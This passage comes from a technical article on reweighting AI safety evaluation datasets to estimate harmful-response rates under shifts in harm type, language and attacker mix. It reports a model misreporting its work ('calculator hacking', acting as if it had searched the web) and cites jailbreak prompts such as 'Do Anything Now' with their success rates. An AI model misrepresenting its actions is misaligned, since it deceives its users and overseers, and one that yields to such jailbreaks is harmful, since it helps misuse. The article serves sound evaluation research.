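# Reweighting safety evaluation datasets to correct subgroup imbalance under distribution shift

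## What a safety evaluation dataset samples, and how it can be unbalanced

A safety evaluation dataset is a collection of prompts that researchers send to an AI language model to estimate how often it responds harmfully. Some are red-team sets, which contain prompts that people or other models wrote to provoke harmful responses, along with the responses and a harm label for each. Others are harm benchmarks, which are fixed lists of prompts, usually sorted by type of harm, that researchers use to compare models. The main result from either kind is a failure rate, the share of prompts to which the model gives a response judged harmful. Researchers also use these datasets to test safety classifiers, which are separate models that label prompts or responses as harmful or benign.

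People usually measure the failure rate on a dataset to learn about something larger, such as the traffic that a deployed assistant will receive. The dataset rarely has the same mix of harms, languages and users as that traffic. Reweighting is a family of statistical corrections for this mismatch. Importance weighting gives an example more weight when its kind is rarer in the dataset than in the population of interest, and less when its kind is more common. Optimal transport, a mathematical theory of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, matches the dataset to the population piece by piece.

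Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a clinical trial to explain what a failure rate measures. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Claiming that the new treatment is better means treating these figures as estimates for a wider population, beyond the patients in the trial. In their framework, an attack success rate, the usual name for the failure rate in red teaming, is also an estimate. The quantity it estimates depends on a "goal distribution", a probability distribution over harmful prompts. They complain that many studies go straight from a vague notion of safety to a prompt set and a table of rates, without stating what quantity the rates are meant to estimate.

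### Where the prompts come from

Evaluators have no complete list of harmful requests to sample from at random, so the mix of prompts in a red-team dataset results from many small decisions. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners about those decisions. Twelve had built their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Those who reused a dataset generally kept its taxonomy, the set of harm categories its creators had used to sort the prompts. One practitioner chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allows a fair comparison with those papers but also repeats their mix of harms.

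How easy prompts are to write also affects what a dataset contains. One interviewee filled most of a set with requests for illegal advice, which he considered "most important and most straightforward", and included less about fake celebrity news. Another found that BeaverTails, a widely used set of harmful questions, repeats the same harmful action in many wordings, so its number of prompts overstates its variety. A third kept only prompts whose responses an automatic classifier had judged harmful. This is worse than an imbalance between harm types, because within every type the remaining prompts are probably harder for a model to handle than the ones ordinary users send.

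Recruitment also shapes the mix, since people write the attacks that occur to them. All 22 interviewees had a computer science background, 15 were PhD students, 19 worked on single-turn prompts rather than longer conversations, and only three came from industry. The sample is too small to estimate frequencies for the field. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that the makers had defined in advance, and that just 34% document which risks they leave out.

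### Four kinds of imbalance

A dataset has class imbalance when its proportion of harmful to benign examples is wrong. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled public datasets to train and test detectors of malicious prompts. Of the 17 datasets in his final count, six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign ones, and six contain both. The pool is 47% malicious overall and looks well balanced, but a detector can do well on it by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. In this pool, anything laid out like an Enron company email is benign, and anything laid out like an entry in a password-extraction game is an attack. A separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time, so a detector could learn this shortcut. A benchmark with only malicious prompts also cannot measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

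The second kind concerns types of harm. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared the prompts used to train models to refuse with the pooled prompts of three benchmarks. Harm types that together made up 14% of the training prompts made up 39% of the evaluation prompts. Malware and cyberattacks alone made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the evaluation prompts. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the harm types, so its mistakes affect the exact shares. The comparison shows that two sets of safety prompts differ sharply in their mix of harms, but neither set is deployment traffic.

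Researchers often study real use through WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. The WildChat shares that Yu and colleagues cite range from 0.05% for self-harm to 5.93% for sexual content, with hate at 0.14% and violence and extremism at 0.79%. A benchmark with equal numbers of self-harm and sexual prompts would therefore overrepresent self-harm relative to sexual content by a factor of more than 100.

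How much the mix of harm types affects a dataset's overall result depends on how much failure rates vary between types, and they can vary a great deal. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports results for Mistral-Large on 300 items from HarmBench, a standard harm benchmark. In one of the three conditions tested, the model complied with 35.0% of requests overall, but with 72.3% of misinformation requests and 4.0% of harassment requests. Removing the 65 misinformation items lowers the same model's overall rate to 24.7%. Patterns of weakness also differ between models. In the audio tests of *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Gemini-3-flash's rate of unsafe responses was 28.2 percentage points below its own average for physical-harm prompts and 17.2 points above it for psychological-harm prompts. For sexual and societal harms, some models were above their own average and others were below.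 A change in the mix could therefore also reverse the ranking of two models.

Datasets can also be unbalanced across languages and user groups. Three prominent safety benchmarks (JailbreakBench, WildGuardTest and Aegis 2.0) cover only English, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025). In WildChat, 46% of conversations (478,498 of 1,039,785) are in English, by the counts in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and may not represent AI use as a whole, but an English-only benchmark doesn't test any of the languages in the other 54%. The omission seems to matter, at least for safety classifiers. When Tasawong and colleagues translated the same general prompts into Southeast Asian languages, the classifiers' average score fell by 5.7 points on a 100-point scale of detection accuracy.

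The share of harmful prompts can also differ between languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a company's report on its own safety classifier, describes an early version of the training data in which the developers had translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The released corpus is still unbalanced, with harmful prompts making up 45.4% of the English portion and 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean portion. Correcting the language shares of such a dataset also changes its overall share of harmful prompts.

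The fourth imbalance lies in the raters, the people who decide what counts as harmful. One team interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues was building a dataset about social stigmas and kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. This excluded stigmas that only people elsewhere would recognise. Tasawong and colleagues had four annotators label each item in one part of their benchmark, and found more disagreement over cultural material than over generic harms. For example, some annotators considered criticism of the Thai royal family safe and others did not. The evidence for this imbalance is weaker than for the other three because, although both cases show that labels depend on who gives them, neither compares the make-up of a rater pool with that of a population. One can weight raters as well as prompts if someone has recorded who the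 raters are.

### Source, target and three kinds of shift

P denotes the source distribution, from which the evaluation examples in effect came, and Q denotes the target distribution, which the result is meant to describe. A hand-picked list is not a random sample of anything, so using P means treating the list as if it were one.

Let f(x) be the probability that the model's response to prompt x is harmful. The failure rates under source and target are then

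R_P = Σ P(x) f(x)  and  R_Q = Σ Q(x) f(x),

where the sums run over all possible prompts, and the error from reporting the first in place of the second is

R_Q − R_P = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] f(x).

The differences in brackets add up to zero, so if f were the same for every prompt, the sum would be zero however unbalanced the dataset. Imbalance biases the average only when the model fails at a different rate on over-represented prompts than on under-represented ones, so the variation in failure rates between harm types matters as much as the skew in their shares.

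Those formulas assume that f is the same on both sides. Statisticians distinguish several versions of this assumption by what can change between P and Q. We write y for the outcome or class of an example.

- Under covariate shift, inputs change in frequency while the outcome given the input stays the same: P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y | x) = Q(y | x). Example: real users ask about medicine doses far more often than red-teamers do, and each such question is as likely to draw a harmful answer as it was in the test.
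- Under label shift, classes change in frequency while the inputs within each class stay the same: P(y) ≠ Q(y), but P(x | y) = Q(x | y). Example: half the prompts in a classifier's test set are harmful against one in a hundred in live traffic, and the harmful prompts in both places are of the same sort.
- Under group shift, subgroups change in frequency while everything within each subgroup stays the same: P(g) ≠ Q(g), but P(x, y | g) = Q(x, y | g), where g is the subgroup. Example: a language with a tenth of the test prompts has four tenths of the traffic, and its speakers ask the same things in both.

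Group shift is a special case of covariate shift when the subgroup can be identified from the prompt, as language usually can. A user's age often can't be identified this way, and the same answer to the same question about alcohol may be harmless for an adult but harmful for a thirteen-year-old. A change in the age mix can therefore change P(y | x) even when nothing changes within either age group.

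Real pairs of datasets need not fit any of these definitions. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell their training prompts from each benchmark's prompts, and scored it by how often it ranked a random prompt from one dataset above a random prompt from the other. Guessing would score 0.5, and the score for two halves of the training data was 0.503. For the three benchmarks, the scores ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. Different shares of harm types would hardly make the datasets this easy to tell apart on their own, so the prompts very likely differ within each type as well. If so, group shift by harm type is the wrong description.

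### An example with two languages

In the following invented case, we assume that group shift holds. An evaluator sends a model 1,000 prompts in two languages and expects language B to be much more common in deployment than in the test.

| | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share under P | Share under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 900 | 36 | 4% | 90% | 60% |
| Language B | 100 | 15 | 15% | 10% | 40% |
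| All | 1,000 | 51 | 5.1% | 100% | 100% |

The raw rate of 5.1% is correct for the list but a poor estimate for the deployment, where the same two language rates would average 8.4%. (The 60/40 split is given here; in practice the evaluator has to choose and defend it.) Collecting more prompts in the old 90/10 mix would not help. With 100,000 of them, the evaluator would again get a rate very close to 5.1% and be more confident in the wrong number. Weights can correct this problem because the table already contains the rate for each language and only the proportions need to change.

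The other problem is a shortage of cases, which no choice of weights can fix. The 15% failure rate for language B comes from 100 prompts. With only ten prompts, one more or one fewer failure would change that rate by ten points, and would change the overall rate by four points if reweighting raised B's share to 40%. Published results include subgroups nearly this small. The 4.0% failure rate for harassment in the Mistral-Large results is one failure in 25 items, so a second failure would have doubled it. Near-duplicate prompts worsen the shortage, because ten rewordings of one request provide little more information than a single version.

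Reweighting only changes how much existing examples count, so it can't correct for a subgroup that has no examples. For instance, no reweighting can make an English-only benchmark represent Thai or Burmese conversations. The only remedy is to collect conversations in those languages.

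## Choosing the population the weights should represent

An evaluator has to choose the target population Q before computing any weights. In the two-language example, Q was a deployment with a 60/40 split. The evaluator could also have weighted the same 1,000 prompts to represent people attacking the model, or to count both languages equally. Each choice gives a different failure rate, and each rate can be correct because they estimate different quantities. The right choice depends on the decision the failure rate will inform.

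| Target | Question | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | How often will users get a harmful response? | Forecasting incidents after a release |
| Attack traffic | How often will people who try to misuse the model succeed? | Testing safeguards |
| Equal weight per subgroup | How does the model do on an average harm type or language, however common each is? | Comparing models without traffic data |
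| Severity-weighted harm | How much harm should we expect, if worse outcomes count for more? | Deciding what to fix first |
| Worst subgroup | What is the failure rate where the model does worst? | Setting a minimum standard for every group |
| Worst bounded reweighting | How high could the failure rate go if the mix changed by up to a stated factor? | Planning for unknown or shifting traffic |

### Ordinary traffic

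Weighting towards ordinary traffic tells a developer how many harmful responses to expect after release. Yu and colleagues recommend a simple version of this. For each type of harm, they calculate

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use.

The refusal rates are from AIR 2024, a benchmark whose categories come from government regulations and company policies, and the prevalences are from WildChat. Multiplying a category's prevalence by one minus its refusal rate estimates the share of all queries that belong to the category and are not refused.

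Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of the prompts about sexual content (80.6%) and about violence and extremism (84.8%). But sexual content makes up 5.93% of WildChat and violence and extremism only 0.79%, so the calibrated frequencies are (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 1.15% and (1 − 0.848) × 0.0079 = 0.12%, almost a tenfold difference. (These refusal rates come from the paper's full results; a short table in the paper swaps them.) The models date from 2024, so their results are used here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

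Yu and colleagues' claim that the calibration "preserves model rankings" is true within one category, where the formula multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but it can fail when we add the categories up. Over the four categories in their results, Claude 3 Opus refused more on average than Llama 3 8B (85.1% against 82.9%), yet its calibrated failure frequencies add up to about 2.0% of queries, against 1.4% for Llama. The order reverses because Opus failed to refuse 31.2% of the prompts about sexual content, against 19.8% for Llama, and sexual content makes up 86% of the four categories' combined prevalence. This doesn't depend on WildChat's exact figures, since with the other three prevalences unchanged, that of sexual content would have to drop to about 0.4% before Opus regained its lead.

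The absolute frequencies are much less reliable. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two automatic classifiers on users' messages. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of them and Detoxify flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. In a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, the OpenAI tool flagged 3.08%. WildChat's users, some of whom came through links on Reddit, also used a free service that required no account, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this anonymity may have attracted more toxic use.

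The formula also assumes group shift, meaning that within each category the model refuses real users' requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. This is doubtful because a language model wrote most of the AIR 2024 prompts, while a flagged WildChat message might be a violent scene from someone's novel that needs no refusal.

### Forecasting a release from earlier traffic

A developer with its own logs can sample from its traffic directly instead of reweighting. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took random ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next response. They checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with an automatic grader and used the share of bad responses as their forecast. After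 the release, they measured the actual rate with the same grader.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. In its most careful test, on GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although the model was already public.

They compared the simulation with forecasts based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts are far too high to use directly as forecasts. For example, GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts but in only about 0.06% of real responses. For each category, the researchers therefore fitted a line relating three earlier models' failure rates on the prompts to their actual rates, and used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into a forecast. The table shows GPT-5.4's results as incidents per 100,000 responses.

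| Category | Actual rate | Simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

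The simulation came closer in six of the nine categories and was less accurate on harassment, violence and self-harm. Its average advantage has a p-value of 0.047, but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The simulation did better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three releases, 13 rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts.

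Assuming that the previous model's rates would not change was harder to beat. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 incidents per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

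To find the source of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Most of the large errors remained, so they came more from differences between the simulated and real environments than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Traffic to one model was therefore a fairly good stand-in for traffic to the next, at least within ChatGPT and over a few months.

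Outside evaluators don't have these logs. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations in place of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The WildChat version still predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study did not test reweighting, since the rival forecasts came from fitted lines and not from weighting the Challenging Prompts to match traffic. But its results show that reweighting could not have corrected the estimate for extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe response to the extremism prompts, so any weighting of those prompts gives an estimated rate of zero. In real traffic, the rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

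Sampling from traffic has the opposite weakness. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for the skew, which would again require importance weights.

### Equal weights and severity weights

Under traffic weighting, a model can fail badly in a small subgroup with little effect on the overall result. If 1% of users write in a certain language and the failure rate in that language rises from 5% to 50%, the overall rate rises by less than half a percentage point. Equal weighting prevents this and needs no traffic data. An evaluator can include the same number of prompts from each category instead of calculating weights. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt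 Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), for example, used five prompts from each of 18 AIR 2024 categories.

The weakness of equal weighting is that the result depends on how the benchmark's makers divided the categories. Opus had a lower average failure rate than Llama 3 8B over the four categories above, at 14.9% against 17.1%. If the makers had split sexual content into two categories with the same failure rates as the original, the averages would be 18.2% for Opus and 17.6% for Llama, reversing the ranking without any change in either model's behavior.

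Severity weighting makes the value judgement explicit. Let s(x) be the seriousness of a failure on prompt x. The severity-weighted failure rate is

Σ Q(x) s(x) f(x) / Σ Q(x) s(x),

which is an ordinary failure rate for a new target whose probabilities are proportional to Q(x) s(x). An evaluator can therefore use the same reweighting methods as for any other target. (If severity depends on the response as well as the prompt, the evaluator has to score each response for severity instead of just marking it harmful or not.)

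Weighting by severity can rank models differently from weighting by prevalence. Opus failed on 2.2% of the self-harm prompts and Llama on 10.0%, but self-harm is so rare in WildChat that this hardly affects the traffic-weighted totals. A self-harm failure would have to count about 160 times as much as any other failure before Opus ranked above Llama. That ratio might be acceptable to someone who thinks of a self-harm failure as a possible death, but not to everyone. Benchmarks offer little guidance. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels in a principled way.

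Severity weights matter only when failure rates differ between serious and minor items. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gave life-safety, compliance and general questions weights of 3, 2 and 1. These weights could have changed the error rate by about 17%, but they changed it by about 4% because errors were only slightly more common on the life-safety questions. The effect was much larger in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), which tests voice systems that take actions during calls. Severity-weighted risk and plain accuracy ranked the 32 systems and baselines quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.48 (identical rankings would give 1). The choice among nine sets of weights also changed how many systems came out riskier than a reference system.

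An estimate of total harm depends on the number of users as well as on the model. Yu and colleagues made such an estimate for conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. That difference in reach alone would produce a gap of about 20 times, so the estimated burden per conversation was higher for Claude. The total could help a public health agency decide where to act first, but it would mislead someone choosing between the two models.

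### Attack traffic

A developer who wants to know whether safeguards will stop deliberate misuse needs a different Q, because most ordinary users aren't trying to break the model. Nobody has shown that harm benchmarks resemble real attack traffic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared the prompts of HarmBench and AdvBench, another standard set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a measure based on word frequencies, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on a neural network's representation of meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055.

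Kaur also measured distances between whole datasets, and the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). The benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic. Kaur stresses that the measurements don't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks, because LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly contains ordinary use. A benchmark could be far from ordinary traffic but close to attack traffic, which is what its makers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

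WildChat provides limited evidence about such attacks. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts, which people copy from the internet to get around a model's restrictions. Success rates ranged from 16% to 71% depending on the prompt. The average success rate depends on whether Q describes attempts or attackers. The best-known prompt, "Do Anything Now", had 531 users, who tried it 2,337 times with 16% success. "Narotica" had only 211 users, but they tried it 3,903 times with 62% success. Weighting the seven success rates by uses gives an average of about 52%, and weighting them by users gives about 44%.

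Weights that correct the mix of attackers' goals don't correct for a difference in the number of attempts. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a description of attack traffic has to include how common each goal is, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack. The number of attempts is one of those conditions. A prompt that works once in 100 tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They found a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries per prompt and its rival had one, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. In their own experiment, they simply put each of 160 harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that makes its responses more random, and got at least one harmful response for 83% of the prompts.

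### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers also change their methods when a model changes. Suppose half of all attacks use method A, which works 40% of the time, and half use method B, which works 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 25%. The developer then fixes the weakness behind method A, which now works only 2% of the time. With the old mix of attacks, the estimated success rate falls to 6%. But attackers who notice the change will switch to method B and succeed 10% of the time. The 6% estimate is too low because Q has changed in response to the fix.

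In such a case, there is no single Q for the weights to match. The mix of attacks depends on the model's failure rates, so it differs between models and changes with each update. Logs of past attacks record what worked against the old model. They can still be useful for representing attackers who copy old jailbreak prompts without checking whether they work, but less so for skilled attackers.

One response is to test an attack strategy as a whole instead of a fixed list of prompts. Kaur argues that each campaign then counts as one unit of evidence. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one to the model's last response, has run one trial, not 100. A single campaign can still be very informative. Suppose a type of campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses on a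 benchmark where unsafe models respond harmfully to one in 1,000 prompts and acceptable models to one in 2,000. A campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model provides no such evidence when it fails, so a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a good test.

### Worst-case targets

Another response is to calculate the worst case instead of estimating Q. For adaptive attackers, we can treat each attack method as a subgroup and report the highest failure rate among them. In the example, this rate falls from 40% to 10% after the fix, which is the success rate that attackers will achieve by switching to the best remaining method. The same calculation applies to languages or user groups, where an evaluator may want every group, however small, to receive a minimum level of safety for reasons of fairness.

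The worst subgroup can be too pessimistic a target, since no deployment consists entirely of one harm type. A bounded version limits how far the mix can change. Let R_g be the failure rate in subgroup g, and let c be the largest factor by which any subgroup's share may grow. The worst bounded reweighting is

R(c) = max Σ Q(g) R_g, over all Q with Q(g) ≤ c P(g).

To calculate it, we give the subgroup with the highest failure rate as much weight as the limit allows, then do the same for the subgroup with the next highest, and so on until the weights add up to 100%. The result is the original failure rate when c is 1, and the worst subgroup's failure rate when c is large enough.

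In the two-language example, language B made up 10% of the prompts and had a failure rate of 15%, compared with 4% for language A. With c = 2, language B can reach 20% of traffic, and the worst-case failure rate is 6.2%. With c = 4, it can reach 40%, and the worst case is 8.4%, the same as in the 60/40 deployment. An evaluator can report 8.4% as the worst case without knowing the true split, as long as language B stays at or below 40% of traffic and the failure rate within each language stays the same.

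An evaluator needs some limit of this kind to infer anything about deployment from a clean test result. Kaur gives the extreme case of a model that fails only on a kind of prompt that is almost absent from P but makes up nearly all of Q. The test would probably find no failures, but the deployed model would fail almost constantly. A limit on c rules this out. If no prompt is more than c times as common in Q as in P, and the model responds to each prompt as it did in the test, then R_Q is at most c times R_P. If the test finds no failures in 520 independent prompts, the size of AdvBench, then R_P is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, and with c = 10, R_Q is below 5.7%. The evaluator has to argue that 10 is large enough, because the data can't show it.

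The comparison between Opus and Llama 3 8B depends on the target population. The figures below come from the four AIR 2024 categories, and the traffic row uses only their relative prevalence in WildChat.

| Target | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per category | 14.9% | 17.1% |
| WildChat mix of the four categories | 28.9% | 19.8% |
| Worst mix with no category above 50% | 24.2% | 20.3% |
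| Worst category | 31.2% | 20.7% |

Opus has the lower failure rate only under equal weights. Under the other three targets, its weakness on sexual content outweighs its better record on the rest.

Worst-case targets also have drawbacks. Like equal weights, they depend on how the data are divided, because splitting a category can raise the highest failure rate but can't lower it. When subgroups are small, the highest observed rate also tends to be an overestimate, because it often belongs to a subgroup whose rate was inflated by chance. For adaptive attackers, the worst case covers only the attack methods in the dataset, so someone who invents a new method can do better than R(c), however large c is.

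## Weights from known group and class shares

Once an evaluator has chosen Q and knows each subgroup's share of it, the weights are simple to calculate. The methods come from survey statistics and research on classifiers. Their published tests used opinion polls, medical records and images, so any safety example below without a cited source is invented.

### The importance-weighting identity

Multiplying and dividing each term of the target failure rate by P(x) gives

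R_Q = Σ Q(x) f(x) = Σ P(x) w(x) f(x), where w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

The right-hand side is an average under P, which we can estimate from the dataset even though none of its prompts came from Q. Owen (2018) points out in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides on simulation, that the division only works if P(x) is above zero wherever Q(x) f(x) is. The source therefore only has to cover target prompts on which the model can fail, but nobody knows in advance which prompts those are, so in practice it must cover everything that occurs in the target.

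Let y_i be 1 if the response to prompt i is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let w_i be the prompt's weight. The plain estimator is

(1/n) Σ w_i y_i,

and it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples from P would be exactly R_Q. The self-normalised estimator divides by the total weight instead of the number of prompts:

Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i.

The self-normalized estimator has a small bias that disappears as the sample grows, but the evaluator needs to know the weights only up to a constant, because dividing by the sum of the weights cancels it. This helps with severity weights, where Q(x) s(x) gives the relative importance of each prompt but nobody knows the total over all possible prompts.

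The self-normalised estimate also always stays between 0 and 100%. Suppose a source is 90% language A and 10% language B, and a random sample of 1,000 prompts includes 120 in language B. With weights of 0.667 for A and 4 for B, the total weight is about 1,067. If the model failed on every prompt, the plain estimator would give a failure rate of 106.7%.

### Post-stratification

Under group shift, a prompt's weight depends only on its subgroup g: w = Q(g) / P(g). In the two-language example, the weights are 0.6/0.9 = 0.667 for language A and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for language B. The 36 failures in language A then count as 24, and the 15 in language B count as 60. The corrected failure rate is (24 + 60)/1,000 = 8.4%, which equals the average of the two languages' failure rates weighted by their target shares. Survey statisticians call this method post-stratification.

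Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) start from the same ratio in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-Population Shifts* but argue that it is usually not the best weight for training a model. With limited data, a heavily weighted minority group makes the model depend too much on a few examples, and a weight closer to 1 can work better. Their result concerns training. An evaluator who moves the weights closer to 1 also gets a less variable estimate, but for a population between P and Q.

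Subgroups can combine several characteristics, such as language, harm type and style of attack. Survey statisticians call each combination a cell. In *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021) explain that finer cells make it more plausible that the examples in a cell represent their counterparts in the population, but leave fewer examples in each cell, and post-stratification has no estimate for an empty one. In their example, a Pew Research Center poll of 2,062 respondents from October 2016, eight characteristics, including education, race and region, produced 12,347 cells. The cells with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population.

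A red-team set that covers 10 languages, 14 harm types and 3 attack styles has 420 cells, so 1,000 prompts would average 2.4 per cell, and many cells would have none.

### Raking, when only separate totals are available

Evaluators often know the share of each language and each harm type in their target population, but not the share of each combination. Raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, finds weights that make the dataset match both sets of shares. According to Pew Research Center, it is the most common way to weight public opinion surveys. It is popular partly because it needs only summary figures, so the shares can come from different sources. An evaluator could take language shares from a company's usage report and harm-type shares from WildChat, if both describe the same population.

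We also split the 1,000 prompts in the two-language example by harm type. The target shares are 60% language A and 40% language B for language, and 40% fraud and 60% self-harm for harm type.

1. Multiply all the language A prompts by 0.667 and all the language B prompts by 4. The languages now match their targets, but fraud has a total of 560 instead of 400, and self-harm 440 instead of 600.
2. Multiply all the fraud prompts by 400/560 and all the self-harm prompts by 600/440. The harm types now match, but language A has slipped to 558 instead of 600.
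3. Repeat both steps until neither changes anything noticeable.

| | Prompts | Failures | After step 1 | After step 2 | Final | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fraud | 600 | 12 | 400 | 286 | 300 | 0.5 |
| A, self-harm | 300 | 24 | 200 | 273 | 300 | 1 |
| B, fraud | 40 | 3 | 160 | 114 | 100 | 2.5 |
| B, self-harm | 60 | 12 | 240 | 327 | 300 | 5 |

With the final weights, the failures sum to 6 + 24 + 7.5 + 60 = 97.5, a failure rate of 9.75%. Correcting for language alone left self-harm underrepresented and gave a rate of 8.4%.

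Raking multiplies the weights of a whole language or a whole harm type by the same factor, so it preserves the dataset's association between the two. In the dataset, the ratio of fraud to self-harm is 2 to 1 in language A and 2 to 3 in language B, so it is three times as high in A. After raking, the ratios are 1 to 1 and 1 to 3, still a threefold difference. The target totals for language and harm type don't establish that real traffic has this association. They would match exactly whether all the fraud requests came from speakers of language B, giving a failure rate of 7.8%, or from speakers of language A, giving a failure rate of 10.4%.

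This matters because moving from fraud to self-harm raises the failure rate by 6 points in language A and 12.5 points in language B. If the increase were the same in both languages, any combination with the right totals would give the same overall rate. Raking is therefore correct if the characteristics are associated in the dataset as they are in the target, or if their effects on the failure rate add up. Both conditions are doubtful for red-team sets, because people collect prompts differently for each language, and a model may refuse a kind of request reliably in English but not in a language with little safety training.

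The 9.75% also depends on what counts as the smallest adjustment. Raking uses a criterion based on entropy to keep the weights as even as possible. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a version that minimises the sum of the squared weights instead, which gives 9.5% in this example. The totals allow values from 7.8% to 10.4%, a much wider range than the gap between the two methods, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

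Many state polls predicted the wrong winner of the 2016 American presidential election, and pollsters learned how much interactions can matter. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite evaluations that found substantial bias in polls that did not adjust for the combination of education, race and region. White voters without a college degree had shifted, particularly in the Midwest, and weights that matched each characteristic separately could miss this. Ben-Michael and colleagues' own method matches the separate totals exactly and the combinations approximately, giving priority to simpler combinations. On the 2016 poll, it balanced the combinations considerably better than raking did. An evaluator with access to traffic logs can solve the problem more directly by counting the important combinations and using those counts as additional targets.

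Matching totals for more characteristics tends to produce more extreme weights. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025) mention trimming, or capping the largest weights, as a remedy in their weighting guide, *Making Online Polls More Accurate*. After trimming, the weighted data may no longer match the targets. They also warn that raking fails, even with unlimited data, if its variables don't account for who ended up in the sample. When Pew Research Center compared weighting methods, raking on demographics alone left an estimated bias of 7.7 percentage points.

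*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) recommends including characteristics that predict the outcome or selection into the survey. For a red-team set, these are characteristics on which failure rates differ or which the prompt writers favoured. The paper also emphasises that survey statisticians set such weights without looking at the responses. Evaluators have good reason to do the same, because if they fix the weights before running any model and use them for every model, nobody can adjust them until a preferred model comes out ahead.

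### Class imbalance as label shift

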